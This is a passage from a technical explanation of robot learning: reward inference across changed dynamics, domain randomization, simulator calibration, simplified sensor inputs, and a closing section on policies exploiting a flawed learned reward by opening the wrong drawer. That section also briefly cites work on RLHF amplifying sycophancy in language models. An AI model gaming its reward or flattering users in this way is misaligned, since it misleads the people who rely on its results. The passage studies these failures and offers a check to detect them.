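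A single expert leaves one free number per state, like φ in the shaping formula. Two experts leave two free numbers per state, but both must lead to the same reward. Let T¹ₐ and T²ₐ be tables of the probabilities of moving between states under action a in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. For each action, place I − γ₁T¹ₐ beside I − γ₂T²ₐ, then stack the results for all the actions into one matrix M. The experts determine the reward, up to an added constant, exactly when

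rank(M) = 2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of states. The rank counts the independent constraints on the 2|S| free numbers. One constraint is always missing, because adding the same constant to every reward never changes behavior.

Rolland and colleagues tested their algorithm on a 100-cell grid with two environments, mixing in random movement with a weight of 0.2 in one and 0.4 in the other. The two environments satisfied the condition, and the algorithm recovered the reward from the two computed experts.

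The condition can never hold if the state includes something that evolves independently of the robot, such as the wind. Nothing a drone does affects how often a north wind blows, so no number of experts can reveal whether a pilot simply likes a north wind, and not knowing is harmless. Rolland and colleagues therefore also give a weaker condition, which guarantees only that any reward that fits the experts' behavior produces the best policy in one specified new environment. In a grid world with wind, demonstrations from four experts facing different wind patterns were enough to plan well under new patterns.

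The rank condition is not enough for real projects, which have a finite set of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, one of which earns a point per step. In the first training environment, the robot's actions have no effect. In the second, one action has an effect of size β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. But when β is tiny, both experts are also nearly optimal under the opposite of the true reward, because their actions hardly matter. With imperfect data, an algorithm could accept that opposite reward. In a new environment where actions do matter, the robot would then keep leaving the good state and lose about 4.8 points, on a scale where staying there forever earns 10.

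Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. For each set of dynamics, the reward changes that leave behavior unaffected form a flat subspace, such as a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. *Principal angles* measure how two such subspaces are tilted relative to each other. The smallest angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the added constant, so the useful one is the next, θ₂. It affects the inferred reward much as the angle between two bearings affects a position found on a map. A small error in either bearing barely matters if they cross at a wide angle, but it can move the crossing point a long way if they are almost parallel.

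Suppose both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. The robot's loss under any new dynamics is then at most

ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ₂/2)]

where η and σ are constants that depend on the problem. Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes the bound about 90 times worse. The constants can also be enormous. For the most common model of the expert, with four actions and γ = 0.9, one factor alone is 4¹², or about 17 million. The formula is therefore more useful for choosing between pairs of simulators than for predicting what a real robot will lose. In a grid world with one computed expert in a north wind and another in an east wind, stronger winds gave a larger angle and better transfer to a south wind.

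A reward learned from a single expert also comes with a guarantee, but only for dynamics close to the original. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result that the smallest change can be disastrous, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit how large the rewards can be. In the two-route example, capping the contact penalty at 30 would keep the drone on route A whatever penalty the algorithm inferred, since 0.1 × 30 is less than 4. The learned reward would be stable, but it couldn't represent a pilot whose penalty is 100.

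Collecting demonstrations under every possible setting would be expensive. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm choose the settings:

1. Ask the expert to demonstrate under each available set of dynamics in turn until the reward estimate is reliable.
2. Work out where the remaining uncertainty about the reward could affect the robot's behavior most.
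3. Ask for the next demonstration under those dynamics, update the estimate and go back to step 2.

With n rounds of demonstrations, the worst loss across the available dynamics shrinks roughly as 1/n, regardless of how many sets of dynamics there are. In experiments, the method needed as few as one-fifth as many demonstrations as the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. For the pilot, it would probably concentrate on gust settings near the point where the choice of route changes.

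The guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as meters flown and contacts with the wall. Someone has to include contacts as a feature before the algorithm can learn how much they matter. The guarantee also assumes an optimal expert, although Villin and colleagues show that a suboptimal expert adds an error proportional to how far it falls short of optimal.

### Restricting what the reward can depend on

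Limiting the form of the reward can also reduce the ambiguity. Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled* over a set of dynamics if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. They prove that a learned reward is disentangled for all dynamics if the true reward depends only on the current state, the learned reward also depends only on the state and explains the expert's policy, and the training environment meets a technical condition on how its states connect. They also prove that only rewards that depend solely on the state can be disentangled for all dynamics.

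Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, trains the learner against a comparison network like the one in Zhu and colleagues' robot arm study. In ordinary adversarial imitation, the finished network is useless as a reward, because it gives every step a score of 0.5 once the learner matches the expert. Fu and colleagues build the network around a function with separate parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

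The h terms absorb the shaping, and g is the reward to keep. The demonstrations came from policies trained on the true reward, not from people. In simulated environments with quite different dynamics, the state-only rewards still produced optimal or nearly optimal behavior, while methods that ignored shaping failed.

The restriction rules out some preferences people care about. For example, a state-only reward can't favor gentle braking unless the state includes something like deceleration. The restriction also doesn't solve the two-route problem. A state-only reward can penalize contact with the wall, but no demonstration includes that contact, so the recordings don't determine how large the penalty should be.

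Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) argue in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the technical condition is too restrictive and hard to check. They propose rank(P − I) = |S| − 1 instead, where P is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the expert's policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. Engineers rarely know P, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a random matrix in which each row is equally likely to be any valid set of probabilities. Under this assumption, the probability that their condition holds approaches 1 as the number of states grows. They conclude that disappointing transfer in earlier studies came from the training algorithms, not the method itself.

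That condition can't be sufficient. If the robot's actions made no difference to where it went, we could learn nothing about the reward from the expert's behavior, but rank(P − I) could still be |S| − 1. Different actions must also have different effects. Rolland and colleagues cite an earlier condition of this kind for state-only rewards, which requires that the differences between the actions' transition tables together have rank |S| − 1. Random dynamics would usually satisfy this condition too, but a robot's dynamics are far from random. The robot moves only to nearby states, and some outcomes that matter on hardware may be impossible in its simulator.

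Zhang and colleagues ran more persuasive experiments. They tested five transfers in simulation, to mazes with a different layout and to a four-legged "ant" with disabled or longer legs. They learned the reward with an algorithm that uses only fresh data from the current policy, then trained the new policy with one that reuses old data. This combination performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all five cases, and better than transferring a cloned policy unchanged. So, at least in simulation, learned rewards can transfer well when the demonstrations contain the relevant information.

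### Three uses of a learned reward

How much a reward has to transfer depends on where the robot uses it.

When training happens only in simulation, engineers use the inferred reward to score simulated runs and put only the finished policy on the robot. Rewards learned from motion capture are often used this way for legged robots.

**Planning on the robot.** The robot predicts the results of several possible actions, scores them with the reward and carries out the best.

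**Continued learning on the robot.** The reward scores real runs, and the algorithm keeps adjusting the policy to raise the score.

Only planning and continued learning expose the reward to real sensors, and with them to reward drift, in which new sensor statistics change the scores of an unchanged situation. In return, they let the robot respond to conditions that the simulator lacked. Even the correct contact penalty won't move the drone to route B unless something also tells it about the gusts:

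| Use of the correct reward | What the drone needs to switch to B |
|---|---|
| Training in simulation only | Engineers add gusts to the simulator before training |
| Planning on the robot | The drone's predictions include the gusts |
| Continued learning on the robot | The drone hits the wall often enough to learn the risk |

If engineers train the policy in the original windless simulator, the drone flies the same route whether they use the correct reward or behavior cloning. Continued learning would eventually correct the route, but there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that no problem appears in the first ten real flights.

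### When to copy and when to infer

Copying is simpler and is a reasonable choice when the robot will work in much the same conditions as the demonstrator. A cloned policy isn't trained to maximize a learned reward, so training doesn't push it toward situations where such a reward is wrong. The main weakness of copying is that it gives the robot no way to work out a new response when conditions change.

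Engineers can make imitation more tolerant of wrong dynamics without relying on a reward that transfers. In *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained a policy in a simulator while an opponent occasionally took over and chose the worst possible action. With a suitable amount of interference, the policy transferred better to an environment with different friction or mass than one trained by ordinary adversarial imitation. The "real" environment was another simulation, and the expert was a trained policy that demonstrated there, not in the learner's simulator. The method also makes the policy cautious about disturbances in general, even though the pilot may mind some much more than others.

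Inferring a reward makes more sense when engineers expect the dynamics to change and can retrain the policy or let the robot plan. They can test the policy under new simulated conditions without bringing the pilot back. If the reward has readable features, they can also ask the pilot whether avoiding one contact is worth flying an extra 100 m, and correct the weight if the answer is no. If they already know that contact matters, writing the penalty by hand takes less work than inferring it from demonstrations.

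Varying the simulated dynamics during recording helps with either method. A policy that can sense the wind could learn from the pilot to take A in calm air and B in gusts. If it can't sense the wind, cloning will blend A and B, as it did with the pedestrian behind the hedge. For an inferred reward, the variations should make the demonstrator trade off goals that might conflict on hardware. A few flights with different gusts could be enough to estimate the contact penalty fairly well, while changing the color of the wall would provide no information about it.

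All of this depends on the pilot treating simulated contacts like real ones. If they stay on A even when half the flights hit the wall, the algorithm will infer a penalty below 8. That may accurately estimate how much the pilot minds hitting a simulated wall, but the real drone would stay on A with such a penalty.

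## Preparing the simulator: randomization, calibration and simplified inputs

A drone trained in still air will fly beside the wall on a gusty day even if its reward is correct, so the simulator has to include gusts. Engineers can simulate a wide range of winds and train one policy to cope with all of them, or they can measure the wind in the real yard and reproduce it. Where simulated and real sensor data differ, they can also simplify the data to a form that is much the same in both.

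### Domain randomization, step by step

Domain randomization replaces one simulator with a whole family of them:

1. List the parameters that might differ on hardware, such as friction, payload, motor delay and lighting. Call the list ξ.
2. Choose a probability distribution p(ξ). Often this is just a range for each parameter, with every value equally likely.
3. Draw a new ξ at the start of each training run and run the policy in the resulting simulator.
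4. Adjust the policy to raise its average return over all the runs.

Gronauer, Kissel and colleagues (2022), in *Using Simulation Optimization to Improve Zero-shot Policy Transfer of Quadrotors*, write the objective as

max_θ E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [ E_{τ∼π_θ} [ R(τ) ] ]

where θ stands for the policy's weights, τ for one run and R(τ) for the total discounted reward in that run. A cloned policy has no return to maximize, so its training minimizes the average difference from the demonstrator's actions over the same distribution.

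The randomization ranges can stay fixed or change during training. *Physical AI* (2026) describes an automatic method that widens each range whenever the policy does well enough within it.

Suppose someone steps into the rover's path 5 m ahead. On level ground, the rover's stopping distance is v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the friction coefficient of the ground and g is 9.81 m/s². The engineers randomize μ between 0.4 and 1.0, and the policy can't sense it. To stop in time on every surface in that range, including the most slippery, the rover can drive at most √(2 × 0.4 × 9.81 × 5) ≈ 6.3 m/s.

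| Ground | Fastest safe speed | Stopping distance at 6.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Dry pavement, μ = 0.8 | 8.9 m/s | 2.5 m |
| Most slippery training surface, μ = 0.4 | 6.3 m/s | 5 m |
| Wet leaves, μ = 0.2 | 4.4 m/s | 10 m |

Suppose a person demonstrated the task at 8 m/s on dry pavement, which was also safe because stopping from that speed takes 4.1 m. The randomized policy drives 1.7 m/s slower on the same pavement, so it departs from the demonstration inside the training range. Outside the range, it fails on wet leaves because it needs 10 m to stop and has only 5 m. Extending the friction range down to 0.2 would make the rover safe on leaves, but it would then drive at 4.4 m/s everywhere, about half the speed that dry pavement allows.

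### Visual and dynamics randomization

*Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) distinguishes *visual* randomization, which varies properties such as lighting, textures and backgrounds, from *dynamics* randomization, which varies physical properties such as mass and friction. In one of the earliest uses of either kind, *CAD2RL* (2017), Sadeghi and Levine trained a drone to avoid collisions in 3D scenes with heavily randomized visuals. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, credit Tobin and colleagues (2017) with popularizing randomization for perception and Peng and colleagues (2018) with popularizing it for dynamics.

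Visual randomization works well with recorded human demonstrations because engineers can render the same run again with different wall colors and the operator's steering is still correct. If they change the friction, the recording is no longer accurate, because the same braking would stop the rover somewhere else. Dynamics randomization therefore needs a reward, an operator who drives again under the new settings, or a privileged expert that can compute new actions.

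Visual randomization also tends to reduce performance less than randomizing physical properties such as friction. A policy loses nothing by ignoring the color of the wall, because color doesn't affect the right steering angle. Friction does affect the right speed, so a policy that can't sense it has to use a compromise speed.

### Deep Drone Racing

In *Deep Drone Racing*, Loquercio, Kaufmann and colleagues (2019) used visual randomization to train a drone to fly through a series of gates. A neural network took in each camera image and output a direction and a speed, which a conventional planner and controller turned into motor commands. The demonstrations came from a privileged expert, which had access to the gates' exact positions. It computed a smooth path through the gates and labeled each image with the direction to a point farther along that path.

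Training in simulation used a cautious form of DAgger. The network flew the drone while it stayed within half a meter of the path, and the expert took over when it strayed farther. The researchers widened the margin as the network improved.

They randomized three aspects of the scene while keeping the track layout roughly fixed:

- **Textures.** The background and floor came from a pool of 30 synthetic textures, and the gates from a pool of 10, mostly red and orange.
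- **Gate shape.** They designed six shapes of about the same size and kept one back for testing.
- **Lighting.** They varied how strongly each surface reflected ambient light and how much it glowed.

In simulated tests against new backgrounds, a policy trained without background randomization did not get through any gates. Varying only the lighting or only the gate shape helped modestly, and the policy did best when everything was randomized.

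To find out which factors mattered for transfer to the real world, Loquercio and colleagues collected about 10,000 real images and measured the network's prediction error on them. They varied the background in every version because earlier work had shown that this was essential. Of the other factors, lighting mattered most and gate shape least. They attribute this to the simulated gates already looking much like the real ones, while the lighting was drastically different.

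This ablation involved no flying, and prediction error can be a poor guide to performance, as the cloned drivers in Grand Theft Auto showed. *Deep Drone Racing* also reports that, in simulation, a larger network predicted more accurately than a smaller one but flew worse at high speed because it took longer to process each image.

The researchers flew the fully randomized policy on a real track and compared it with a policy trained on real images of that track. They collected those images by carrying the drone by hand, because a half-trained network might have crashed it. The images were taken under two lighting conditions, with either four lamps or two lamps on. Over ten repeats in each condition, the two policies performed about equally well. With only one lamp on, the simulation-trained policy did better. This supports varied training data more than simulation itself, because adding real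 images taken with one lamp might have closed the gap.

Randomizing the background also meant that the policy could not use landmarks to find its way when no gate was in view, as a policy trained on the real track could. It had to rely on regularities in the track layouts, such as always turning right when no gate is visible. Loquercio and colleagues expect that this strategy would probably fail on a figure-eight track. The drone might then make a well-controlled turn in the wrong direction, much as the CoinRun agent ran competently past the coin, and adding more textures would not prevent it.

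Which factors matter most depends on the robot and the simulator. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested five factors on robot arms and found that varying the camera position and table height helped more than varying the background, lighting or clutter. As in *Deep Drone Racing*, randomizing everything at once worked best.

### Calibration

Calibration, or *system identification*, fits the simulator's parameters to measurements from the real robot. Gronauer and colleagues did this for the Crazyflie, a drone that weighs 28 grams:

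1. Fly the real drone in circles for about an hour using its built-in controller, and log its motion and motor commands.
2. Start the simulator from thousands of the logged states and replay the logged commands for up to half a second.
3. Measure how far the simulated motion departs from the logged motion.
4. Adjust the simulated thrust, motor lag and overall delay to make the mismatch as small as possible.

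In simplified form, they looked for the ξ that minimizes

Σ_t δᵗ · d( x_t^sim(ξ), x_t^real )

where x_t is the drone's state at step t, d is a weighted distance between states, and δ is slightly below 1, so that later steps count for less. The longer replays gave a delay of about 18 milliseconds and a motor lag of about a tenth of a second.

Gronauer and colleagues then trained 81 policies with various combinations of lag and delay and made 243 real flights, each capped at 20 seconds. Policies that set the motor power directly typically flew for the full 20 seconds if their training values were close to the calibrated ones, but often failed otherwise. Policies that only commanded a rate of rotation, and left the motors to a conventional controller, were much less sensitive to wrong values. Policies that commanded a tilt angle did worst, and the researchers suspect that these commands were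 too infrequent.

Calibration is ambiguous in much the same way as inferring rewards. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot arm pushing a block across a table. The resistance could come from a heavy block, a rough table or both, and the pushing data can't show which. Calibrating the simulator to the wrong explanation is harmless on that table but not on a smoother one.

Sometimes no parameter values fit because the simulator leaves out something important, such as a part that bends. Engineers can then train a network on real data to correct the simulator's predictions.

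A calibrated simulator also matches the robot and its surroundings only as they were when measured. If the engineers measured μ = 0.8 on a dry day and trained the rover only at that value, it could learn to drive at 8.9 m/s. On wet leaves it would then need 20 m to stop, twice as far as the randomized rover.

### Randomizing a calibrated simulator

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters in Learning A Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real RL Policy for Quadrotor Control?*, tested calibration and randomization together, also on a Crazyflie. The policy learned to follow a path by trial and error, without a demonstrator, and was rewarded for staying close to the path and changing commands smoothly.

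They calibrated four parameters and trained a policy on those values, then trained more policies with one parameter randomized, set 30% too high, or both. The table gives the real drone's average distance from a figure-eight path, in centimeters. The average was 2.8 cm for the policy trained with all four parameters calibrated and none randomized.

| Parameter changed | Correct value, ±10% | Correct value, ±30% | 30% too high | 30% too high, ±30% |
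|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 4.1 | 6.6 | Failed | Failed |
| Inertia | 3.6 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Motor lag | 4.0 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Thrust coefficient | 3.4 | 5.0 | 10.7 | 3.5 |

Randomizing around the correct value made tracking worse for every parameter. It helped only when the thrust coefficient was wrong, where it cut the error from 10.7 cm to 3.5 cm. For inertia and motor lag, using a value 30% too high did less harm than randomizing by ±30% around the correct one. (The researchers flew one trained policy per setting, so differences of a few millimeters may be due to chance.)

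If the ±30% range was centered on the wrong mass, as the description suggests, it ran from 0.91 to 1.69 times the true mass. In that case, the drone couldn't follow the path even though the range included the true mass.

The smoothness reward also made a large difference. Penalizing changes between successive commands gave the 2.8 cm result, whereas penalizing the size of the commands gave 6.6 cm. Smoothing the commands with a filter instead made the drone fail at every speed tested. The reward includes smoothness, which is not part of the task, because abrupt commands can work in simulation but destabilize a real drone. Giving smoothness too much weight makes the drone less agile. Engineers who add such a term are changing the objective to make the policy transfer, so they should check that the resulting behavior is still what they want.

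### Broad ranges or accurate models

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, got a very different result with a racing drone. Their policy passed 5 to 7 gates in a 12-second real flight when trained on calibrated values alone. With ±10% randomization it passed 38 or 39, and a policy randomized broadly enough to fly two different drones passed 31. The result probably differed partly because Ferede and colleagues' policy set the motors directly, which Gronauer and colleagues found requires a more accurate simulator. Chen and colleagues' policy sent its commands through a conventional controller that they had also calibrated.

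Both results fit the view, common in 2026, that engineers should measure what they can and randomize what remains uncertain. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend reducing the reality gap first, then training the policy to overcome the rest. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives similar advice for tasks that need speed or precision, because a policy trained on widely different dynamics can be too cautious even on a typical robot. For example, *AdaDexTrack* (2026) calibrated each joint of a robot arm and hand by comparing real and simulated responses to the same commands, then used wider randomization for the objects the hand would hold.

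Rizvi and Tomar tested the tradeoff directly with a simulated pendulum whose mass and length they hid from the learner. They varied the number of measurement runs and the width of the randomization, and trained 250 policies. Scores were negative, with higher being better:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Wrong initial guess, no randomization | −771 |
| Wide range that includes the true values | −749 |
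| Estimate from 10 measurement runs, no randomization | −344 |

Randomizing over the wide range worked barely better than using the wrong guess, even though the range included the true pendulum, because a single policy for so many pendulums was mediocre on each. Once the learner had any measurements, adding randomization around the estimate lowered the score.

This case favored measurement because only two parameters were unknown, and the simulator could match the "real" pendulum exactly once they were correct. Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more valuable when the simulator leaves out effects such as friction or delay. In their tests, randomization helped when the initial guess was very far off and no measurements were available.

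*Point Bridge* (2026) notes that choosing good randomization ranges and calibrating a simulator both take substantial manual effort. *Trajectory-based actuator identification via differentiable simulation* (2026) points out that the real system may fall outside the chosen ranges.

Another option is to train on varied simulations but let the policy adapt to the system it controls. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, argue that randomization makes a policy conservative if it can't tell which system it is controlling, since it must choose actions that would work even on the weakest one. They trained a separate expert for each of 1,000 simulated drones, then trained one policy with memory to imitate them all. During flight, this policy infers how the drone responds and adjusts within milliseconds. They tested it on ten real drones weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. *Phys2Real*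 (2025) takes a related approach with robot arms, giving the policy an estimate of the object's physical properties and updating it during the task.

An adaptive rover could drive at up to 8.9 m/s on dry pavement and slow to 4.4 m/s on leaves. But if it detects low friction only from wheel slip, it may reach the leaves going too fast. A person would probably see the leaves and slow down beforehand.

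The case against broad randomization ranges applies mainly to dynamics. The drone and robot arm studies both found that more variation in appearance was better, as expected if the right action doesn't depend on appearance.

### Simplified inputs

Another way to handle differences in appearance is to give the policy inputs that leave out much of what simulators render badly, such as surface texture and reflections. Instead of a raw image, the policy can receive a depth map, which gives the distance to each point, or a segmentation, which labels each pixel as path, wall, person and so on. It can also receive feature tracks, which record how distinctive points such as corners move across successive images.

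In *Deep Drone Acrobatics*, Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to fly a drone through loops and rolls by imitating an optimal controller. This program used the drone's exact simulated state to repeatedly compute the best commands for following a planned maneuver. The policy received feature tracks, processed motion-sensor readings and the planned maneuver.

They also gave a mathematical argument for simplified inputs. Their first lemma says that a policy's extra cost on the real robot is limited by the difference between real and simulated sensor readings:

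J(π_real) − J(π_sim) ≤ C · K · E[ D_W(M, L) ]

J is the expected cost of a flight, so lower is better. M and L describe the readings that the real and simulated sensors produce in the same state. D_W is the *Wasserstein distance*, roughly the smallest average change that would turn one set of readings into the other. K limits how sharply the policy's commands can change with its inputs, and C limits how much a difference in commands can add to the cost. The lemma ignores differences in how the real and simulated motors respond.

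Now let f be a way of simplifying the readings, such as extracting feature tracks, that brings the two sets closer together or at least no farther apart:

D_W( f(M), f(L) ) ≤ D_W(M, L)

The proof of the second lemma shows that using f instead of raw readings lowers the upper limit on a policy's gap between simulation and reality, assuming that C and K don't increase. It doesn't show that the gap itself shrinks, as the lemma states. The limit could fall from 10 to 4, for instance, while the gap rises from 1 to 3. The lemma also doesn't address whether f keeps enough information to do the task.

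The experiments are more convincing. In simulation, a policy that used raw images completed one maneuver in 80% of runs with the training background and in none with new backgrounds. The feature-track policy succeeded every time in both cases. During training, the researchers slightly varied the drone's thrust and sensor biases but not the appearance of the scene.

On the real drone, the feature-track policy completed all 30 flights, ten each of a power loop, a barrel roll and a Matty flip (a backward loop that starts with a half turn), without a safety pilot stepping in. A version with no visual input completed 29 of 30, so these short flights give little evidence of how much the feature tracks helped. In simulation, the tracks helped more on longer sequences, where errors in the motion-sensor estimates build up.

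An abstraction may discard information that the demonstrator cared about. Suppose an operator passes people at 2 m and shrubs at 0.5 m, but the two look the same in the rover's coarse depth map. If they are equally common, a policy cloned with squared error will pass both at 1.25 m, which breaks the 1.5 m limit for people. It would do so both in simulation and on hardware, so comparing its behavior across them would not reveal the problem. A segmentation that labels people would preserve the distinction if it recognizes real people reliably.

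### When the objective is wrong

Randomization prepares a policy for the kinds of variation its designers thought to include. It does not correct a wrong objective and can make its consequences worse.

Suppose someone steps out in front of the rover in every training run. The rover earns one point for each meter per second of speed and loses c points if it can't stop within 5 m. Its top speed is 10 m/s, and μ is equally likely to take any value from 0.4 to 1.0. At speed v, the rover fails to stop wherever μ is below v²/98.1, so between 6.3 and 9.9 m/s its expected return is

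v − c · (v²/98.1 − 0.4) / 0.6

With a collision penalty of 10, the best speed is 6.3 m/s, as before. With a penalty of 4, it is about 7.4 m/s, and the rover fails to stop on a quarter of the surfaces it trained on. The policy learns to drive at that speed because the reward for going faster outweighs the penalty for those collisions.

If the engineers respond by adding wet leaves to the training range, so that μ runs from 0.2 to 1.0, the highest-scoring speed under the lower penalty rises to 10 m/s, the rover's top speed. The rover then can't stop in time on any surface. It doesn't slow to 4.4 m/s, which would let it stop safely everywhere, because it scores higher by driving at top speed and incurring the penalty every time. With a penalty of 10, the same change would slow it to 4.4 m/s, as the engineers intended.

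The rover that learned to drive to the wall has a similar problem. It needs variation in the position of the flag, just as the CoinRun agent needed variation in the position of the coin. Varying the friction, lighting and textures would only help it reach the wall in more conditions.

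## Checking whether training has exploited the learned reward

Errors in a learned reward can also cause objective failures like that of the rover at the wall. If the reward gives high scores to behavior the engineers don't want, training in simulation makes the policy good at it, and the policy then does it on hardware.

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training had exploited the learned reward, using a robot arm that had to open one drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores videos of robots.

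### How Robometer scores a run

In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained an existing vision-language model (a network that takes in images and text) to estimate, for each frame of a video, how far the robot has progressed with an instruction and how likely it is to have finished. The training data contain more than a million recordings of people and of 21 types of robot.

In a recording of a successful run, the progress label rises from 0 to 1 over time. Failed runs have no obvious labels, so the model also learns to pick the better of two recordings. Some pairs match a success with a failure at the same task, and others match a normal recording with one that runs partly backward. In a third kind of pair, only one recording shows the instructed task, and the model learns to assign no progress to the other, however well the robot performed.

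With Robometer as the reward, a policy on a real robot arm improved from a 20% success rate to 85% in at most 45 minutes of practice. With RoboReward, the success rate reached only 55%, partly because RoboReward often gave top scores for picking up the wrong object.

### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion policy, which refines random numbers in steps into a short sequence of actions. The policy first learned from 167 drawer demonstrations (they don't say whether a person or a program gave them). It then practiced in simulation for 5,040 attempts per training run. The reward for each attempt was the probability of success that Robometer estimated at the last frame.

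The instruction was "open the middle drawer", and the upper drawer started partly open. A run was a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. If it didn't, and the arm had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out, the run was a *wrong-object failure*. The labels came from the simulator's record of the drawer positions, which Robometer never received.

As a control, the researchers trained the same starting policy on a ground-truth reward, which measured how far the middle drawer was open. They then ran policies from both groups, without further training, on a real Franka Research 3 arm with a full-scale replica of the simulated cabinet.

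| Training | Success, simulation | Wrong object, simulation | Success, real arm | Wrong object, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy only | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Ground truth | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The simulation results for each reward combine five training runs, with 512 test cases for each trained policy. Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 points (95% interval ±3.4) and wrong-object failures by 10.9 points (±3.6). Training on the ground-truth reward raised success by 13.9 points (±4.4) and changed wrong-object failures by only 1.6 points (±3.6). Only the reward differed, so it caused the extra wrong-object failures. Training on RoboReward had a similar effect.

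Each hardware result comes from 120 trials, split evenly across three training runs for the trained policies. The arm opened the wrong drawer in 10 trials before training, 29 after training with the Robometer reward and 12 after training with the ground-truth reward. The wrong-drawer rate was 14.2 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the ground-truth reward, with a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0. The Robometer policies succeeded in 21 trials, compared with 13 for the starting policy, but that difference could be due to chance.

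The Robometer policies' success rate fell from 27% in simulation to 18% on the real arm, but they opened the wrong drawer in roughly a quarter of runs in both. Among runs that ended in either success or a wrong-object failure, the share that went to the wrong drawer was 48% in simulation and 58% on the real arm. For the ground-truth policies, it was about a third in both.

### Why the usual checks passed

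Engineers usually check whether a learned reward scores successes above failures, and whether the success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks.

A common measure for the first check is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure. Random scores would give 0.5, and Robometer's result on the starting policy's simulated runs was 0.850. But only 72 of the 424 failures were wrong-object failures. The other 352 mostly made little progress, so they were easy to tell from successes. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two groups:

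(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Against wrong-object failures alone, Robometer was barely better than chance.

Robometer's scores reflected the type of task but not which drawer the instruction meant. When the researchers rescored videos from the drawer task with the instruction "pick up the cup", the scores fell almost to zero. With "open the top drawer", runs that had opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, while runs that had opened the top drawer, the wrong one in the original task, averaged 0.60. Robometer's training pairs may explain this. A recording of a different task often looks so different that the model can reject it without identifying which object the instruction refers to. Luo and colleagues recommend adding recordings of the same action on another object in the same scene.

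The success rate rose because training turned some attempts that had achieved little into successes, but it turned others into wrong-object failures. The researchers tracked this in a second study, which started from a policy already trained on learned rewards. Across five training runs, 302 of these unproductive attempts became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures.

### Which outcomes grow under optimization

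Training against a learned reward often includes a charge for moving away from the starting policy. The new policy π then maximizes

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward for a run and π₀ is the starting policy. The KL divergence measures how much the two policies' distributions of runs differ, and β sets the price of that difference. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), which is about language models, gives the exact solution:

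π_β(τ) = π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

Each possible run τ has its original probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by β. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reward model gives every success 0.65, every wrong-drawer run 0.60 and every other failure 0.15. With β = 0.5, the outcomes change as follows:

| Outcome | Before | exp(reward/0.5) | Before × exponential | After |
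|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20% | 3.67 | 0.73 | 34.8% |
| Wrong drawer | 15% | 3.32 | 0.50 | 23.6% |
| Other failure | 65% | 1.35 | 0.88 | 41.6% |

The products add up to 2.11, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common even though it scores below success, because it scores far above the ordinary failures. When optimization is weak (large β), an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward exceeds the average over all runs, which is 0.32 here. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) identifies the same condition for language models that learn to agree with their users.

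With much stronger optimization, small differences in reward can determine which outcome is most common. At β = 0.02, successes would make up 94% of runs and wrong-drawer runs only 6%. If wrong-drawer runs scored 0.70 instead of 0.60, they would make up 90% and successes 10%. This collapse in success is the familiar form of *reward over-optimization*, in which the learned reward keeps rising while real performance falls. With the same faulty score of 0.70, weaker optimization at β = 0.5 would still raise the success rate from 20% to 33%, so an early rise in success doesn't rule out a later collapse.

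Luo and colleagues observed such a collapse in a restricted version of the drawer task, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise sequences for a frozen policy. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

### A check before training

The growth condition depends only on the starting policy's runs and their scores, so engineers can test it before training:

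1. Run the starting policy on the test cases.
2. Label each run as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every run with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the runs they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other run, so the check compares the average for wrong-object failures with the average for all runs. It gives a warning here because wrong-object failures averaged 0.61, while all runs together averaged 0.32.

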